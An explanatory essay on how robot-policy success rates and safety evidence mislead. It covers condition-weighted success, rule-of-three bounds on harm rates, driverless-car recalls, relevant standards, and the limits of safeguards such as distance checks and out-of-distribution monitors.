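If a robot policy succeeds on 95% of familiar chores and 65% of unfamiliar ones, a laboratory where a tenth of the test chores are unfamiliar will report a 92% success rate. A customer will get 80% from the same policy if half the chores in their home are unfamiliar. Both figures are correct, but the customer will see 20 failures in every 100 chores instead of the eight implied by the laboratory's result.

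A reader can convert one figure into the other only if the laboratory reports the two rates separately. Even then, the rate that matters most to the customer may rest on the fewest trials. A tenth of 200 rollouts is 20, and 13 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 43% to 82%. The customer's overall rate could then be from about 69% to 88%, even if the 95% is exact. Splitting the rollouts evenly would have served this customer better.

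"Unfamiliar" also covers many conditions with very different success rates. In general, with $w_c$ as the share of use under condition $c$ and $s_c$ as the success rate there,

$$R = \sum_c w_c\, s_c$$

On X2Real's simulated tabletop tasks, the strongest policy had an average success rate of 53.9% in conditions like those in its training data and 34.3% in changed ones. But its success rate at putting a cup on a plate fell from 90% to zero, while its rate at sliding a ring onto a rod rose slightly, from 17.5% to 20%. The averages would badly mislead a customer who mainly needs a robot to handle cups. On three tasks with a moving base, X Square Robot changed only the background and the look of the table, and successes fell from 70 in 120 attempts to 6 in 120.

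The success rate $s_c$ in an untested condition could be anything from 0 to 1. If untested conditions make up 5% of use, they add five percentage points of uncertainty to the overall success rate. A customer may well accept that, but the same uncertainty about an injury rate is much harder to accept.

In homes, the weights have to come from observation, such as cameras or logs in a sample of customers' homes. They can also change after the sale, because people who trust a robot are likely to ask it for more. A deployer can instead choose the weights by restricting where the robot works and what it will accept. A factory that keeps the lighting, bins and parts constant can make $u$ very small without improving the policy. A good result in a factory therefore supports deployment in that factory much better than deployment in a home.

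### From task success to safety

A success rate counts all failures equally, whether the robot leaves a towel on the floor or knocks a kettle onto a child. Suppose robot A fails at 20% of its chores, always harmlessly, while robot B fails at 5%, and one in ten of those failures hurts someone or damages something. Robot B has the better success rate but does harm in one chore out of 200.

A robot can also cause harm while completing its task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published in 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used a video model to look for unsafe behavior. When asked to close a laptop, the policy closed it with a pair of scissors still inside. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", it touched a person's hand on the way. The team then recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. To count unsafe behavior,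 evaluators therefore need to label every rollout for safety, whether or not the robot completed the task. In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues similarly record collisions and wrongly grasped objects even in successful runs.

Finding such a failure is strong evidence against a robot, but finding none is much weaker evidence in its favor. If the robot does harm with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The values of $p$ that remain plausible at the 95% level are those for which this chance is at least 5%:

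$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \lesssim \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without harm | Harm rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At five minutes per trial, 30,000 trials would take one robot more than three months, running day and night. If a single harmful failure occurred, establishing the same bound would take about 47,000 trials. Even a harmful failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a thousand robots that each do 20 chores a day would average two harmful failures a day.

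The trials must also take place in the conditions where the robot will operate. Thirty thousand runs without a harmful failure in homes without children provide no direct evidence about safety around toddlers. Repeated trials in one home also provide less evidence than trials in different homes, because hazards such as a dangerous staircase are the same each time. Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 covered 30 homes. Even if no harmful failure had occurred in any of them, the robot could still do harm in almost 10% of similar homes if each were given the same trial.

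Simulated trials can't simply replace the missing real ones. If a simulator never shows a certain kind of harm, 30,000 clean simulated trials provide no evidence about how often it occurs, and even if 100 matched real trials were also free of it, its rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Current simulators are weakest at modeling contact between objects, as the folded glasses and the imaginary lifts show, and many injuries involve contact. Simulation is better suited to searching for failures, as the Gemini Robotics Team did. But the team selected scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, so the share of unsafe runs doesn't estimate the rate in a home.

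### Two recalls of driverless cars

Household robots run by VLAs have only a short public record, so the better-documented cases involve driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six meters as it tried to pull over. According to Cruise's recall report, the software pulled the car over because it had misclassified the crash as a side impact. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation that month, and in November the company recalled 950 cars.

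Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor collision, but it was wrong here because the software had misidentified what had just happened. The case can't be used to estimate how often household robots will injure people, because they are lighter and slower than cars and Cruise's software had a different design. But robots also need a fallback for when something goes wrong, and putting down a pan or backing away can be dangerous if the robot has misidentified the situation.

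In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software on 444 cars the following February. Its cars had by then driven more than seven million miles without a human driver, yet the software had still failed on this combination of vehicles. The second crash shows that copies of one policy don't fail independently, so if a company installs the same policy in robots in 10,000 homes, all of those robots will share its flaws.

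Large-scale use can eventually provide the evidence that trials can't. In 2025, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with crash data for human drivers and reported far fewer injuries. Makers of household robots don't have this much operating data, and they lack a good human baseline because minor household accidents, such as breaking a glass, aren't recorded the way car crashes are.

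### What standards and laws require

None of the main standards and laws sets a minimum success rate in unfamiliar conditions. They mostly govern the machine that the policy controls and how its maker argues that the machine is safe.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | Published | A risk assessment, reliable safety functions and, where people share the space, limits on contact |
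| ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively, including humanoids | In preparation | Not yet final |
| UL 4600, mainly for driverless vehicles | Published | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough for a stated use |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | A risk assessment that covers autonomous behavior, and outside assessment of some self-learning safety components |
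| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight, and stated levels of accuracy and robustness |

UL 4600 comes closest to testing all three inferences, because it requires the maker to define where the product will operate and defend the assumptions behind its evidence. It doesn't specify how many trials are enough. Like the ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

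The AI Act addresses the second inference most directly. Developers of high-risk systems will have to use training and test data that reflect the setting where people will use the system, including its geography. A company with test results only from California would then have to explain why they are relevant to homes in Naples. But the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk, broadly, only when the AI serves a safety function and the product needs outside assessment. Some household robots may therefore be exempt, and the duties don't yet apply to any of them.

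The Machinery Regulation is easier to apply to narrow machines than to general ones. It requires makers of machines with self-evolving behavior to keep them within a defined task and movement space. That is easy for a robot that sorts brackets, but a robot advertised for any chore barely has a defined task. It is also unclear whether a policy that stops learning before the sale counts as self-evolving. These questions don't arise under ISO 10218, which doesn't cover household robots.

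### Do other safeguards make up for an overclaim?

Engineers can reasonably reply that nobody should rely on a policy for safety. They can give a robot weak motors and a separate system that stops it when someone comes too close, have a person watch it, and release it gradually. If these safeguards work, a paper that exaggerates generalization leads to disappointed customers rather than injuries.

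The arithmetic supports this argument. With an independent safeguard,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{dangerous action}) \times P(\text{safeguard fails} \mid \text{dangerous action})$$

If each factor is at most 1%, harm occurs in at most 1 chore in 10,000. By the rule of three, bounding each factor at 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, so 600 trials could replace 30,000 (with slightly less confidence, since either bound could be wrong). But the second 300 trials must test the safeguard on dangerous actions like those the policy will take in use. If the team tests only hazards it thought of, the second factor may be much larger in a home.

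A simple safeguard can be robust because it doesn't have to understand the scene. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, placed a distance check between a language model and a robot's wheels. For a forward movement of length $d$, the check requires

$$l(\theta) - |d| \ge d_{\min}$$

in every direction $\theta$ within a set angle of the robot's path, where $l(\theta)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle according to a laser scanner. An unfamiliar sofa stops the robot as reliably as a familiar one. The check covers only forward movement, however, because the researchers treat turning and stopping as inherently safe. For a small wheeled robot that is reasonable. A robot carrying a ladder could hit someone by turning, and a laser scanner can miss a glass door.

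Force limits have a similar gap. The technical specification that ISO 10218 has since absorbed allowed a robot to press on a person's hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. Far less force is dangerous if the robot is holding a knife, and a robot can start a fire in a microwave without touching anyone. Stopping isn't always safe either. An industrial arm can freeze when it loses power, but a humanoid that balances actively falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. This is a central difficulty for the humanoid standard.

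Human supervision is often weakest when a system has worked well for a long time. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that its software was not designed to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own software was driving.

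A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs could in principle hand over control before the policy fails. A common design turns each camera image into an embedding, measures its distance from the training data, and makes the robot stop or ask for help if the distance exceeds a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using only familiar images, without examples of accidents. In the earlier example with half of the chores unfamiliar, suppose the monitor stops the robot from attempting 80% of the unfamiliar chores and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 100 chores, the robot fails at about six instead of 20, but completes only 52 instead of 80.

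Even this tradeoff is possible only if a greater embedding distance means greater danger. RADAR's embeddings changed more after several visual edits than after the knife moved, so a monitor using them would flag the harmless edits before the moved knife. It would also miss a carton that looks ordinary but is unusually heavy. If it checks once a second and wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, it will interrupt a ten-minute chore about 30 times. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce the interruptions but make it react later.

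Another kind of monitor detects the failure itself. Tseng and colleagues infer the robot's movement from the generated video and end the rollout if it differs too much from the commanded movement. Without this check, their simulator's correlation with reality fell from 0.929 to 0.871. A similar check on a real robot might detect that an arm has stopped following its commands, but only after something has gone wrong. Judging whether a task has succeeded is also difficult. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 detectors based on vision-language models, in which the best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. A safety monitor that missed 23% of dangerous actions would reduce harm by a factor of about four, whereas the calculation above assumed a factor of 100.

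Staged release is the only one of these safeguards that also produces the missing evidence. Ten robots in ten homes, each doing 20 chores a day, would complete 30,000 chores in 150 days under real conditions. But ten homes are a small sample. Even if the robots caused no harm in any of them, they could still cause harm in about a quarter of similar homes. Using a hundred homes for 15 days would give the same number of chores and reduce that possible share to 3%, but would leave less time for rare events to occur in each home. The people in the first homes face the risks that the trials didn't rule out, so the company should tell them what it has and hasn't tested, and decide in advance which incidents will halt the expansion.
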